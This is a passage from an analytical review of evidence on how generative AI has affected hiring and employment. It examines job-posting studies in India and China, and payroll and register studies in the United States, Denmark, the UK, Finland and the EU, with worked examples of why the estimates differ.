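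If a fall in advertisements does reduce employment, it does so over years. If 15% of people in replaceable jobs leave each year, employers normally replace them all, and hiring then drops by 5.8%, employment in those jobs is 0.9% lower after one year and 2.2% lower after three. Ordinary growth at a successful company can outweigh a decline that small, but the decline can accumulate. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, identifies a drop in hiring as the main cause of the later fall in young people's employment in exposed industries.

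The two studies also cover different employers. Huang and colleagues count advertisements from every firm that recruits online, whether or not it uses AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink study affiliates of companies that adopted it. If a translation agency adopts AI, cuts its prices and takes customers from three rivals, it may well hire more people while the rivals stop recruiting. Employment would then rise at the adopter while advertisements for translators fell across the country.

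## Job effects so far in India, China and other developing countries

The best case against the view that rich countries lose jobs first comes from export services, meaning the call centres, back offices and software firms in poorer countries that serve customers in richer ones. The 84-economy comparison could easily have missed job losses in these industries, because its result for developing countries is an average.

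Export services employ many people in India and the Philippines. India's technology and outsourcing industry had 5.4 million jobs in 2023 and contributed 7.5% of GDP, according to the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025). The World Bank puts employment in Philippine outsourcing at about 1.3 million. These figures show how many jobs AI could affect, but not whether it has reduced employment.

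India has around 600 million workers, so 5.4 million jobs are about 0.9% of employment. The Philippines has roughly 50 million, and 1.3 million jobs are about 2.6%. If AI removed a fifth of these jobs, India would lose 0.2% of its employment and the Philippines 0.5%. In a typical high-income country, 14.2% of jobs are at risk of automation, and losing fewer than one in 25 of those would be enough to match the Philippine loss as a share of employment.

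The exception also applies to only some developing countries. In research for the World Bank, Kruse and Yu found that export-linked jobs are more exposed to AI in high-income countries than elsewhere. Countries such as Ethiopia and Viet Nam, where many people work in farming or manufacturing, specialise in the least exposed jobs.

### How AI in one country removes or creates jobs in another

Suppose an American bank pays a company in Manila to answer its customers' calls. The bank might install a chatbot that handles simple requests before they reach a person, or the Manila company might buy similar software and handle the same calls with fewer staff. The bank might also move the remaining work back to the United States, because lower Philippine wages save it little once software answers most calls.

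AI could also bring more work to Manila. Translation software might let the company serve customers in Japan or Germany, and a tool that suggests answers could make its service better and cheaper. Whether employment then rises depends on how much more business the lower price attracts. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price.

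Suppose AI lets each worker handle 25% more calls. The same number of calls then needs 20% fewer workers, and the company passes on the saving as a 20% price cut.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, calls rise by 12% and employment falls by 11%.
- With an elasticity of 1, calls rise by 25% and employment stays the same.
- With an elasticity of 1.5, calls rise by 40% and employment grows by 12%.

If the company keeps the saving as profit, there is no price cut to attract customers, and employment falls by the full 20%.

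Demand for a Manila call centre's services may well be highly sensitive to price, because a lower price can win work from call centres in Ohio as well as more calls from existing customers. A moderate price cut could win a lot of business when a bank's alternative was an American worker, but if the alternative is a chatbot, the call centre has to compete with the price of software and may not be able to cut its own price enough.

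### Job advertisements in South Asia

The most detailed evidence of actual job effects comes from the World Bank study, which draws on 28 million online job advertisements from 2020 to 2025, mostly for white-collar work in Indian cities. The researchers sorted occupations by their exposure to AI and by complementarity, the index the IMF uses to estimate how far a job is shielded from replacement by AI. After ChatGPT's release, monthly listings for the most exposed and least shielded white-collar occupations fell by about 20% relative to less exposed ones.

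Exposure to AI alone did not reduce hiring. Listings for lawyers, teachers and architects, whose jobs are highly exposed but hard to replace, followed much the same trend as listings for less exposed jobs. Among occupations that are easier to replace, listings for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators. Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's, while more senior jobs showed no change.

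These are relative falls in a growing market. Listings for the most exposed occupations without complementarity grew by an average of 41%, compared with 96% for the least exposed. If each group began with 100 listings, the most exposed group would end with 141, which is 28% fewer than the other group's 196.

### Why the estimates of 1.6% and 20% differ

The World Bank has also compared South Asian firms, instead of occupations, by their exposure to AI. It reported that after ChatGPT's release, job postings declined by only 1.6% at a firm more exposed than three-quarters of all firms, relative to one more exposed than a quarter of them. The estimate covers 196,202 firms that were already hiring before the release.

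The two estimates can both be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that replaceable jobs make up 4% of advertisements at the less exposed firm and 12% at the more exposed one, and that each firm cuts its advertisements for those jobs by 20%. Total advertisements fall by 0.8% at the less exposed firm and 2.4% at the more exposed one, a difference of 1.6 percentage points even though both firms made the same 20% cut.

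The 20% figure applies only to a small group of occupations, and the 1.6% figure is how much more total hiring slowed at firms that were more exposed to AI. Neither is the share of South Asian jobs that AI has eliminated.

The slowdown was larger at firms with closer links to other countries, such as South Asian affiliates of foreign multinationals, than at local firms without foreign customers. The World Bank attributes this to multinationals' ability to move automated tasks easily across borders, and says local suppliers with foreign customers face some of the same pressure. This is what one would expect if AI adopted in rich countries were removing jobs in poorer ones.

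The South Asian result is suggestive, but it doesn't show where the work went. Local firms have also been slower to adopt AI, which could produce the same pattern without any work leaving South Asia. In the 41-country study by Chandar and Klein Teeselink, total employment at affiliates of companies that adopted AI grew modestly, if anything.

### Slower hiring alongside growing exports

Some of the largest effects were in business services, which include outsourced back-office, IT and software jobs. The World Bank found that job postings in these occupations grew 35% more slowly than others after ChatGPT's release, and wages fell 8% relative to other jobs. By March 2025, 12% of business services postings listed AI skills, compared with 4% elsewhere.

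India's exports of technology services kept growing rapidly even as hiring slowed. If foreign customers had been taking large amounts of work home, exports should have weakened. The pattern suggests instead that Indian firms were getting more work out of each employee. In that case India keeps much of the productivity gain, although this does little to help the graduates whom the firms would otherwise have hired.

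AI may not be the only reason for the slowdown. Listings for exposed jobs dropped immediately after November 2022, when few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that was only weeks old. The end of the pandemic hiring spree and higher interest rates abroad could also have slowed recruitment at Indian software firms. The study's method controls for fixed differences between occupations and monthly changes that affect all of them, but not for a slump confined to software and outsourcing.

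Overhiring could also explain why exports and hiring diverged, since a firm with idle programmers can take on more work without recruiting. It is harder to explain the fall for call-centre agents by overhiring, because they were less central to the technology boom. AI is probably part of the cause, but the 35% gap is too large to attribute to it with confidence.

Some cuts may also be temporary. Reuters quoted Ramani Dathi, chief financial officer of an Indian staffing company, as saying that firms that cut staff by 50% after adopting AI tools were coming back within months because they still needed people to manage the tools. Her company supplies flexible staff, so it has a commercial interest in this account.

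### China

Research on Chinese online job postings from 2018 to 2024 also found that generative AI had displaced workers. In its summary of the research, the World Bank calls the effects "nontrivial" but gives no figure to compare with India's 20%. The effects fell disproportionately on entry-level jobs, high-wage positions and highly educated workers, particularly in larger and more economically advanced cities.

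Entry-level workers were among the most affected in both China and South Asia, but the effects differed by education. In South Asia, postings that required only secondary education fell by 24% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while postings for college graduates did not change. The two may differ because India's exposed jobs include a lot of routine work for foreign customers, whereas Chinese firms were using AI in professional work for their own market.

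China is a different kind of exception because its office workers mostly serve domestic customers, so AI adoption abroad is unlikely to explain much of the effect. Within China, the losses were concentrated in the places most like a rich country. A middle-income country can evidently lose jobs to its own AI adoption if its firms adopt AI quickly and its cities have many professional jobs.

In China, a property slump and a government crackdown on technology, finance and private tutoring companies also hurt graduate hiring during these years, especially in big cities, which makes AI's effect harder to isolate. ChatGPT was not available there, so firms had to wait for domestic chatbots, and a change in hiring in late 2022 would be weaker evidence of AI's effect than in India. AI has also created some jobs in China. Algorithm engineering is the leading new AI-related profession there and has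 made up a notable share of postings that mention AI skills since 2022.

### Why studies of offshored services disagree

Studies of AI's effect on offshored services have found mixed results. Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI increased the offshoring of services to developing countries by making firms more productive. Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect on US trade in services. Betai and Chen (2026) found that generative AI reduced outsourcing on online platforms where clients hire freelancers in other countries.

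An older Indian study, *AI and services-led growth* (Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, 2023), also found losses. It compared growth in postings for AI specialists with growth in all other postings on India's largest jobs website from 2010 to 2019. The comparison covered about 25,000 establishments, each defined as one firm's operations in one city. For every extra 1% of growth in AI postings, growth in other postings was 3.6 percentage points lower. Managers and professionals lost most, while demand for lower-skilled occupations rose.

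An effect of 3.6 percentage points for each 1% seems implausibly large, and the method may explain why. Copestake and colleagues' instrument was how well each establishment's earlier jobs matched AI's capabilities. An establishment one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 1.93% faster growth in AI postings. Multiplying the two numbers gives about 7 percentage points slower growth in other postings over roughly seven years, which is easier to believe.

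The larger estimate is too high if exposed firms also bought AI software without hiring specialists, because the measured effect of a few AI job postings would then include the effect of that software.

| Research | Work and technology studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and O'Kane | Offshored services, before ChatGPT | Gains |
| Bastos and Nayyar | US trade in services | No measurable effect |
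| Betai and Chen | Online outsourcing, generative AI | Losses |
| Copestake and colleagues | Indian service firms, machine learning, 2010–19 | Slower growth in postings |
| World Bank | South Asian postings, generative AI, 2020–25 | Fewer postings for replaceable jobs, but growing exports |

One reason for the disagreement is that the technology changed. Before ChatGPT, companies mostly used AI to make predictions, such as which borrowers would default. That could make a firm more productive and give it more work to send abroad, but it could not provide the services that India and the Philippines sell, such as writing code and answering customers.

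How soon outsourced work is lost also depends on the type of contract. A client who pays a freelancer for each translation can switch to a chatbot the next day, but a bank with a five-year call-centre contract cannot. Losses should appear early on freelance platforms, though they may overstate what will happen at larger firms. The World Bank's job postings also leave out freelancing, which is a significant source of work for young South Asians with mid-level skills.

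Trade figures can also miss job losses because they record the value of services, not how many people produced them. If an Indian firm exports the same value of software with 10% fewer programmers, the trade figures don't change. The two studies of Indian job postings don't follow work across borders, so they can't rule out that some of it went to other countries or new firms.

The evidence of early losses is strongest for individual online tasks and for hiring into jobs that AI could replace. The evidence that rich countries are bringing outsourced work home on a large scale is much weaker.

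### Why small losses can matter

In Kenya, services highly exposed to AI, such as information technology, finance and professional services, provided only 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019. Similarly, India's technology and outsourcing industry employs about 0.9% of the country's workers but produces 7.5% of its GDP, so its output per worker is roughly eight times the national average.

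If Kenya's economy grew by 5% a year, a 19% contribution to that growth would be 0.95 percentage points. Halving the growth of these services would lower national growth to about 4.5%, a large effect for an industry that employs one worker in 50. People who work in these services also spend their pay at local businesses, so some of the harm would reach people whose own work AI cannot do.

However, the Kenyan figures don't show that losing these jobs would end the growth. If AI let Kenyan firms produce more with fewer people, the services could still contribute 19% of growth, or more, while employing less than 2% of workers. The larger danger to growth is that foreign customers stop buying. If firms automate and keep their customers, the problem is getting the gains to people who no longer work there.

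The same percentage loss of jobs can also do more harm where there are few other good jobs. Some countries in the Middle East and North Africa have youth unemployment above 25%, concentrated among the educated. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have tried to become regional centres for exported services, but a graduate in Amman who misses out on an outsourcing job has fewer alternatives than one in London.

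### The "white-collar bypass"

Gmyrek and colleagues describe a longer-term danger they call "white-collar bypass dynamics". If AI takes over clerical tasks before poorer countries have created many clerical jobs, their workers may never get the route into decent work that such jobs once gave people in today's rich countries. The researchers compare this to premature deindustrialisation, in which manufacturing's share of employment starts to fall while a country is still much poorer than the United States or European countries were when their shares began to fall.

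These losses would be jobs that are never created, so they would not appear in dismissals. A country with few clerks today has low exposure, even if it might otherwise have had many in 2040. A poor country could therefore have later and smaller measured losses than a rich one but give up more of its future office jobs.

In South Asia, the fall in job postings was concentrated among entry-level jobs and those requiring only secondary education, through which people would enter office work. The World Bank found that exposure to AI, adjusted for how far AI could complement workers rather than replace them, peaked among workers aged 21 to 25.

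The effect on jobs so far is small compared with the existing shortage of jobs. Since 2010, South Asia has created an average of about 10 million jobs a year for about 16 million new entrants to the labour market. The World Bank classes 7% of the region's jobs as highly exposed to AI and poorly shielded from it. If 7% of new jobs were of this kind, there would be 700,000 of them a year. A 20% cut would remove 140,000 and increase the annual shortfall of 6 million jobs by just over 2%. Even if the exposed share were twice as high, the increase would be less than 5%.

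This calculation counts a relative fall in job advertisements as an actual loss of jobs, so it may overstate the losses so far. It also assumes that the cut stays at 20%, while the bypass argument mainly concerns what happens if AI improves and the cut grows.

AI could also open office work to more people. In several experiments, including one with customer-service agents, less skilled workers gained the most from using it. If a school leaver with an AI assistant can do work that used to require a degree, employers in poorer countries might hire more school leavers. But so far, job postings in South Asia have fallen most at the level where these workers would start.

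The effect on women may also differ from the historical pattern. In South Asia, women are less exposed to AI than men, and only 32% of them are in the labour force, compared with 77% of men. AI may therefore displace more men than women at first, and the women who lose out may be those who would otherwise have taken office jobs later.

It is reasonable to warn of the bypass, but researchers have not shown that it is happening. A proper test would compare office jobs' share of employment in developing countries with their share in today's rich countries when those had similar incomes, and check whether the share in developing countries grew more slowly after AI spread. A few years of job advertisements are not enough evidence. Even a slowdown might not be due to AI, because ordinary office software has been reducing the need for typists and filing clerks for decades.

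### Export jobs in AI hardware

Some developing countries are gaining work from making the equipment that AI needs. Chips, electronics and other goods that the World Trade Organization classes as AI-enabling rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these exports by value. The largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, in that order.

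This work employs people in factories, mines and construction, including many without a degree, so it could offset some office job losses. The number of jobs it adds is unclear, because export values can rise when chips become more expensive, and much of the value comes from chip design and other specialised work in a few countries.

The gains also go largely to different people. The Philippines and India, where outsourcing is most important, are not among the five largest developing-country exporters of this equipment. India is among the top ten destinations for foreign investment in data centres, along with Brazil, Thailand and Malaysia. But it is still unclear how many jobs data centres will create, and few would suit former call-centre workers.

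## Employment records in the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Japan

A fall in job advertisements matters most if fewer people end up in work, which payroll records can show. In the United States, employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other young workers since late 2022, while total employment has kept growing. Danish records now show less hiring at small firms that adopted AI early. The evidence from other rich countries is thinner, and none of them has clearly been hit before the rest.

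### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at American firms. It tracks millions of these workers monthly up to September 2025. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% from late 2022, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%.

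The main result was a 16% fall in employment for young workers in exposed jobs relative to those in less exposed jobs, after controlling for firm-level shocks. These are events that make a whole company hire more or fewer people, such as the loss of a large customer. Without the control, trouble at a few software companies could look like an effect of AI, because those companies employ many young people in exposed jobs.

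The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, divided them into fifths and compared the fifths within each firm, a method that Bagnoli and colleagues later adapted. In simplified form, the model is:

*employment in a fifth at one firm = its usual size there × the firm's overall change that month × the change common to that fifth at all firms*

Suppose the number of young staff at a firm falls from 100 to 90 in its least exposed jobs and from 100 to 76 in its most exposed jobs. The model attributes the 10% fall to conditions at the firm and counts only the remaining gap, which is 16% because 76 is 16% below 90. This control cannot remove a change that affects one type of job at every firm, such as a lasting shift to remote work.

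In an August revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and led with a simpler comparison of headcounts. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

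The 19% has no control for firm-level shocks, so it is not an update of the 16%. After the researchers filled in missing occupation codes and improved how they link ADP's codes to outside data, such as the exposure scores, the raw gap stayed much the same, but the estimates with firm controls became more sensitive to choices of method. Those estimates still point to a decline, though their precision depends on which firms are in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused. The 16% figure is therefore less secure than it looked in 2025.

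The gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose the most exposed jobs has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, but the rate at which firms hire young people into exposed jobs has fallen further behind. Base pay has changed little by comparison, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Why the gap isn't a national job loss

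Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample was only 1.9% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. The two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI held 57% of the age group's jobs at the start. Their decline lowered the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

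Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. If AI had caused the whole gap between their exposed and less exposed jobs, the shortfall after three and a half years would be at most about 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. That would be a serious problem for new graduates, but it is small enough that ordinary job growth could offset it in national totals.

A relative gap can also count the same person twice. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten people who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, though everyone has a job. The American changes of −11% and +10% are close to this example. The ten might still be worse off if they had trained for years to be programmers.

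In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. He pointed to an unemployment rate of 4.2% in June and roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years.

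McCrory's evidence counts strongly against mass displacement, but it is compatible with the Stanford results, since graduates who take other jobs don't count as unemployed. US statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so comparisons between exposed and other workers leave out graduates who have never worked, the people a fall in entry-level hiring hurts first.

### What else could explain the American gap

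The August revision tests several rival explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how young workers' employment changed from November 2022 to June 2026 in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. It includes only firms that were in the data continuously from 2018.

| Control | Relative change |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
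| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Suitability for remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result. The most sensitive jobs, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss some of the harm higher rates did to software and finance. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changes the result little, so the end of the technology hiring boom is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

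The small effect of remote work conflicts with Lambert and Schindler's finding that remote work could explain much of the decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible to the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a lower share of young people among new hires. The disagreement probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job postings with a seniority rating for each role, while the payroll study used workers' ages.

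Education is the most serious alternative explanation, since controlling for it halves the gap. Exposed jobs employ far more graduates, and in the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates never make up more than 35% of an occupation's workforce. It is therefore hard to find jobs that differ in exposure but not in education. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger estimate is better. The smaller estimate is better if demand for graduates fell for other reasons or the pandemic left students less prepared.

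The decline in young people's jobs in exposed occupations is hard to attribute to AI alone, because it began two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed jobs, these jobs gained about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, early in the pandemic, and have since lost about 30. By the time ChatGPT was released, the decline had cancelled out the pandemic gain. A simple return to normal would have stopped there, but exposed jobs lost another 17 points relative to the least exposed, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked.

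There is also no sign that the gap has widened much faster as AI has improved. The 19% shortfall grew by an average of nearly half a percentage point a month up to July 2025, and by slightly less than that over the next 11 months. Both figures come from rounded percentages, so the difference between them may not be meaningful.

The best evidence for AI's involvement comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by whether people mostly use Claude to automate tasks or to help them do the tasks themselves. Employment of young workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. The effect shrank steadily with age, and there was no comparable fall where people mainly used Claude for help. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. Declines were also sharpest in the states that use Claude most, though those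 states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

AI has probably caused part of the 19% gap, but the evidence doesn't support attributing all of it to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's causal effect.

### Is the gap as large outside ADP's customers?

ADP's sample contains more large firms and more exposed occupations than the American economy as a whole. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large national household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 percentage points for 2022 to 2024 and was not statistically significant. The gap in the ADP data for the same years was 13.2 points.

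The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in less exposed jobs by 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. The results differ for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew 24.5 points faster in exposed jobs than in less exposed ones in the survey, but 7.4 points slower in ADP. Schools, hospitals and government offices may have hired many of the young office workers whom private firms did not.

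The US Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey after revising its migration estimates, which may explain part of the disagreement. Without weights, the survey's gap rises to 4.7 points, still far below ADP's. The 19% is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

Another US study, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses the Current Population Survey, from which the government calculates the unemployment rate. It compares young people in highly exposed jobs with those in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. It finds that young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by roughly 12% to 13% in relative terms, even though the number of them in those jobs hardly changed. A relative fall like this can come from growth alone, either in young people's other jobs or in older people's exposed jobs.

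### Danish firms that adopted AI early

Danish data can show whether a firm that stopped hiring young analysts was using AI, which exposure studies cannot. Statistics Denmark has surveyed firms about AI every year since 2022, including a year when the EU's statistical office dropped the question, and a register records every wage payment in the country. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, combines the survey and the register to follow firms that first reported using AI in 2023.

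Adopters were larger than other firms and had more staff in exposed occupations, so a direct comparison would have mixed these differences with the effect of AI. The researchers instead estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, extended it forward, and measured how far employment later departed from it. Relative to firms without AI in the same industry, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

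A firm can be 11% below its expected employment path without dismissing anyone. A firm with 50 staff that had been growing by 4% a year would expect to have about 56 after three years. If it stopped growing instead, it would still have 50, about 11% fewer than expected.

The whole shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent staff, where employment was about 15% below its path. Employment at larger adopters stayed on its path, although they too shifted staff from exposed to less exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment was about 25% below trend in exposed occupations and 7% below in others. The decline came from reduced hiring and was sharpest among young, university-educated workers. Wages were not affected.

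It is surprising that only small firms fell behind, because a large office can more easily cut one job when ten people each save an hour a day. Perhaps small firms can change their hiring plans faster. But their employment swings more from year to year, which makes a path based on two years less reliable. Those two years also included the recovery from the pandemic.

Suppose a firm grew by 7% a year in 2021 and 2022 but would normally grow by 3%. After three normal years, it would be 11% below the path extended from 2021 and 2022, even if AI had no effect. For this to explain the Danish result, adopters would need to have had much more temporary growth than other firms. The close match before 2023 is only weak evidence against this, because the researchers fitted each path to those same two years. A mistaken path would also make the gap widen in roughly a straight line, as it did, but it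 is less obvious why it would produce a much larger shortfall in exposed occupations.

The estimate has also changed with the method and the data. In June 2026, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler had put the fall at about 8% over two years in *Prompting Change*, a presentation at the Bank of England. The estimate rose to about 14% when they reweighted the other firms to resemble adopters. The estimates all show a fall, but the researchers don't claim to have found a causal effect, because a firm may decide to adopt AI and hire fewer people as part of the same plan.

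### Why Danish employment hasn't fallen

The early adopters that fell behind employ too few people to noticeably change total national employment. Employment fell in industries with high exposure to AI, but AI adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between exposure and decline across industries. The rest arose because these industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said that the expected transformation had begun. According to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026), she thought that people who might have joined firms that had adopted AI had found jobs elsewhere. *Nationalbanken* (Myllerup, 2026), an article in the Danish business newspaper Børsen, reported that she would not call it a sign that AI had begun to take jobs in Denmark.

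Finding work elsewhere is easiest while most employers are not cutting back. In 2023, 15% of the surveyed firms used AI. By September 2026, 59% did, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's podcast page *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). If later adopters respond as the early ones did, workers will have fewer other employers to turn to. But the early adopters may have been unusual, and large firms, which employ many of the workers, have not reduced their total staff so far.

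### Two Danish studies with different answers

Before the central bank's study, Denmark was the standard example of a rich country where AI had not affected jobs, based on work by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. The latest version of that work, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records up to December 2024. The survey covered 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers.

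Workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and recorded hours as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2% on either. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots also had no unusual change in total hours or in hiring of young people. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps to explain how AI could change their work without reducing the number of workers.

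The central bank's data run for nearly another year, but that can't be the whole explanation. Bonin and colleagues had already found a 6% shortfall two years after adoption, around the end of Humlum and Vestergaard's data. Several other differences probably matter more:

- Bonin and colleagues compared firms that were using AI in 2023 with firms that reported no use. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces by whether they encouraged chatbots in late 2024. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces with no encouragement, tools or training, so the two groups were less different.
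- The central bank found a shortfall only at small firms. An average that gives large workplaces more weight could easily miss it. Humlum and Vestergaard also included teachers, whose employers have less reason to cut staff when software saves time.
- Some of Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates let adopters follow their own trend over the whole period. That removes differences unrelated to AI, but it also absorbs part of any effect that grows steadily.

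The studies agree that wages have not changed and that national employment shows no clear effect. They differ on what happens at firms that adopt AI. The central bank's study is better suited to detecting a slow change because it has later data and a clearer comparison group. The main reason for caution is that it relies on each firm's earlier path.

The United States and Denmark are also more alike than people have assumed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues contrasted a 13% fall in the United States with effects below 1% in Denmark, but the US figure was for young people in exposed jobs and the Danish one was for chatbot users in general. Humlum and Vestergaard found fewer young people in several exposed Danish occupations. Overall, between October 2022 and December 2024, the early-career share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%.

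Workplaces that encouraged chatbots could account for at most 0.14 points of that fall, or less than a quarter. Young Danes in exposed jobs lost ground largely for reasons unrelated to whether their employer encouraged chatbots. The same might be true of young Americans, but the American payroll records can't be used to check this because they don't identify which employers use AI. Employers could still be holding back on hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger found sharp falls in junior employment at American firms that adopted generative AI.

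### The United Kingdom, Finland and the wider EU

British evidence is similar to the American payroll data. According to Bagnoli and colleagues, Bouke Klein Teeselink's 2025 study, *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, found that employment fell mostly in junior positions, because employers hired less. Comparisons after April 2025 are harder to interpret because payroll taxes and the minimum wage both rose in Britain that month. Those increases probably hurt hiring most in shops and restaurants, where exposure to AI is low. That would make exposed jobs look better by comparison and could hide some of AI's effect.

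Using Finnish population records, Kauhanen and co-authors found only small differences in employment and wages between more and less exposed occupations in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, too small to distinguish from zero. This doesn't make Finland an exception, because a comparison that averages over all ages would find little difference in the United States either. Employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs there has kept pace with that of other workers.

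Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank. They found that, across the EU, adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% and had no adverse effect on a firm's employment in the short run.

Aldasoro and colleagues used the adoption rate of similar American firms as an instrument for each European firm's adoption of AI. But if demand for logistics, say, were booming in both Europe and America, the boom would lead logistics firms to buy AI and hire more people, which could hide any job losses from AI.

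The EU study also relied on company accounts, which are coarse data for this purpose. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their Danish analysis with annual accounts instead of monthly wage records, plausible effects ranged from a fall of about 8% to a rise of 5%. A larger sample gives more precision, but you still can't tell from annual totals whether a firm has replaced three junior analysts with two experienced ones.

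Economists at the European Central Bank compared firms that did and didn't use AI, allowing for differences such as size, age and investment, and likewise found no sign that AI was replacing jobs. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026), almost 90% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 60% of those with fewer than ten. With use so common, "using AI" may mean little more than someone having tried a chatbot, and the remaining non-users are an increasingly unusual comparison group.

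### Japan as a test case

None of these employment studies reports results for Japan, so they can't show whether young Japanese workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind. A Japanese version of the payroll comparison would be especially useful because the Bank of Japan kept interest rates at or below zero until March 2024, two years after American rates began to rise. If young Japanese workers in exposed jobs had also started falling behind in 2023, higher domestic interest rates could not be the reason.

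In early 2026, working-age people in Japan were about 72% as likely as Americans to use generative AI, while average exposure was almost the same. If AI had caused the entire American shortfall of 19%, and its effect rose in proportion to use, Japan's shortfall would be 13% or 14%. This is a rough upper-end guess, since AI probably caused only part of the American shortfall and Japanese employers might respond differently.

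The effect could also appear later in Japanese records. Large Japanese companies traditionally hire graduates together each April and make their offers many months in advance. A firm that decided in the summer of 2025 to cut its next intake might not have fewer employees until April 2026. The number of young people in Japan is also falling, so a drop in young workers alone would not show that AI was the cause. That would require comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs.

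### Do the losses start at the same time?

The declines that researchers found began at about the same time. The American hiring gap opened after 2022 and the Danish shortfall in 2023. Bagnoli and colleagues found early-career declines of similar size at large American and EU firms. These records are no evidence that the United States lost jobs to AI a year or two before Europe.

The similar timing is weaker evidence of an AI effect than it may seem, because a shared economic shock could also start a decline in both places at once. If AI is a cause, the decline should grow faster where firms use it for more work. The Danish adopters and the American states with heavy Claude use fit this pattern, but the national studies' methods differ too much to test it between countries.

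The sizes below can't be ranked either, because the American 19% comes from comparing young people in different jobs, while the Danish 15% comes from comparing small firms with their own earlier growth. A dash marks results that cover only particular firms or jobs.

| Country | Study and data | Dates | Group affected | Size | Did the whole economy move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP payrolls | November 2022 to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations | 19% below the pace of other young workers | No widespread displacement |
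| United States | Same study, American Community Survey | 2022 to 2024 | Ages 22–25, most against least exposed fifth | 2.2 points, not significant | – |
| Denmark | Bonin and colleagues, AI survey and wage register | 2023 to late 2025 | Early adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff | About 15% below their own path; 11% for all early adopters | Little effect |
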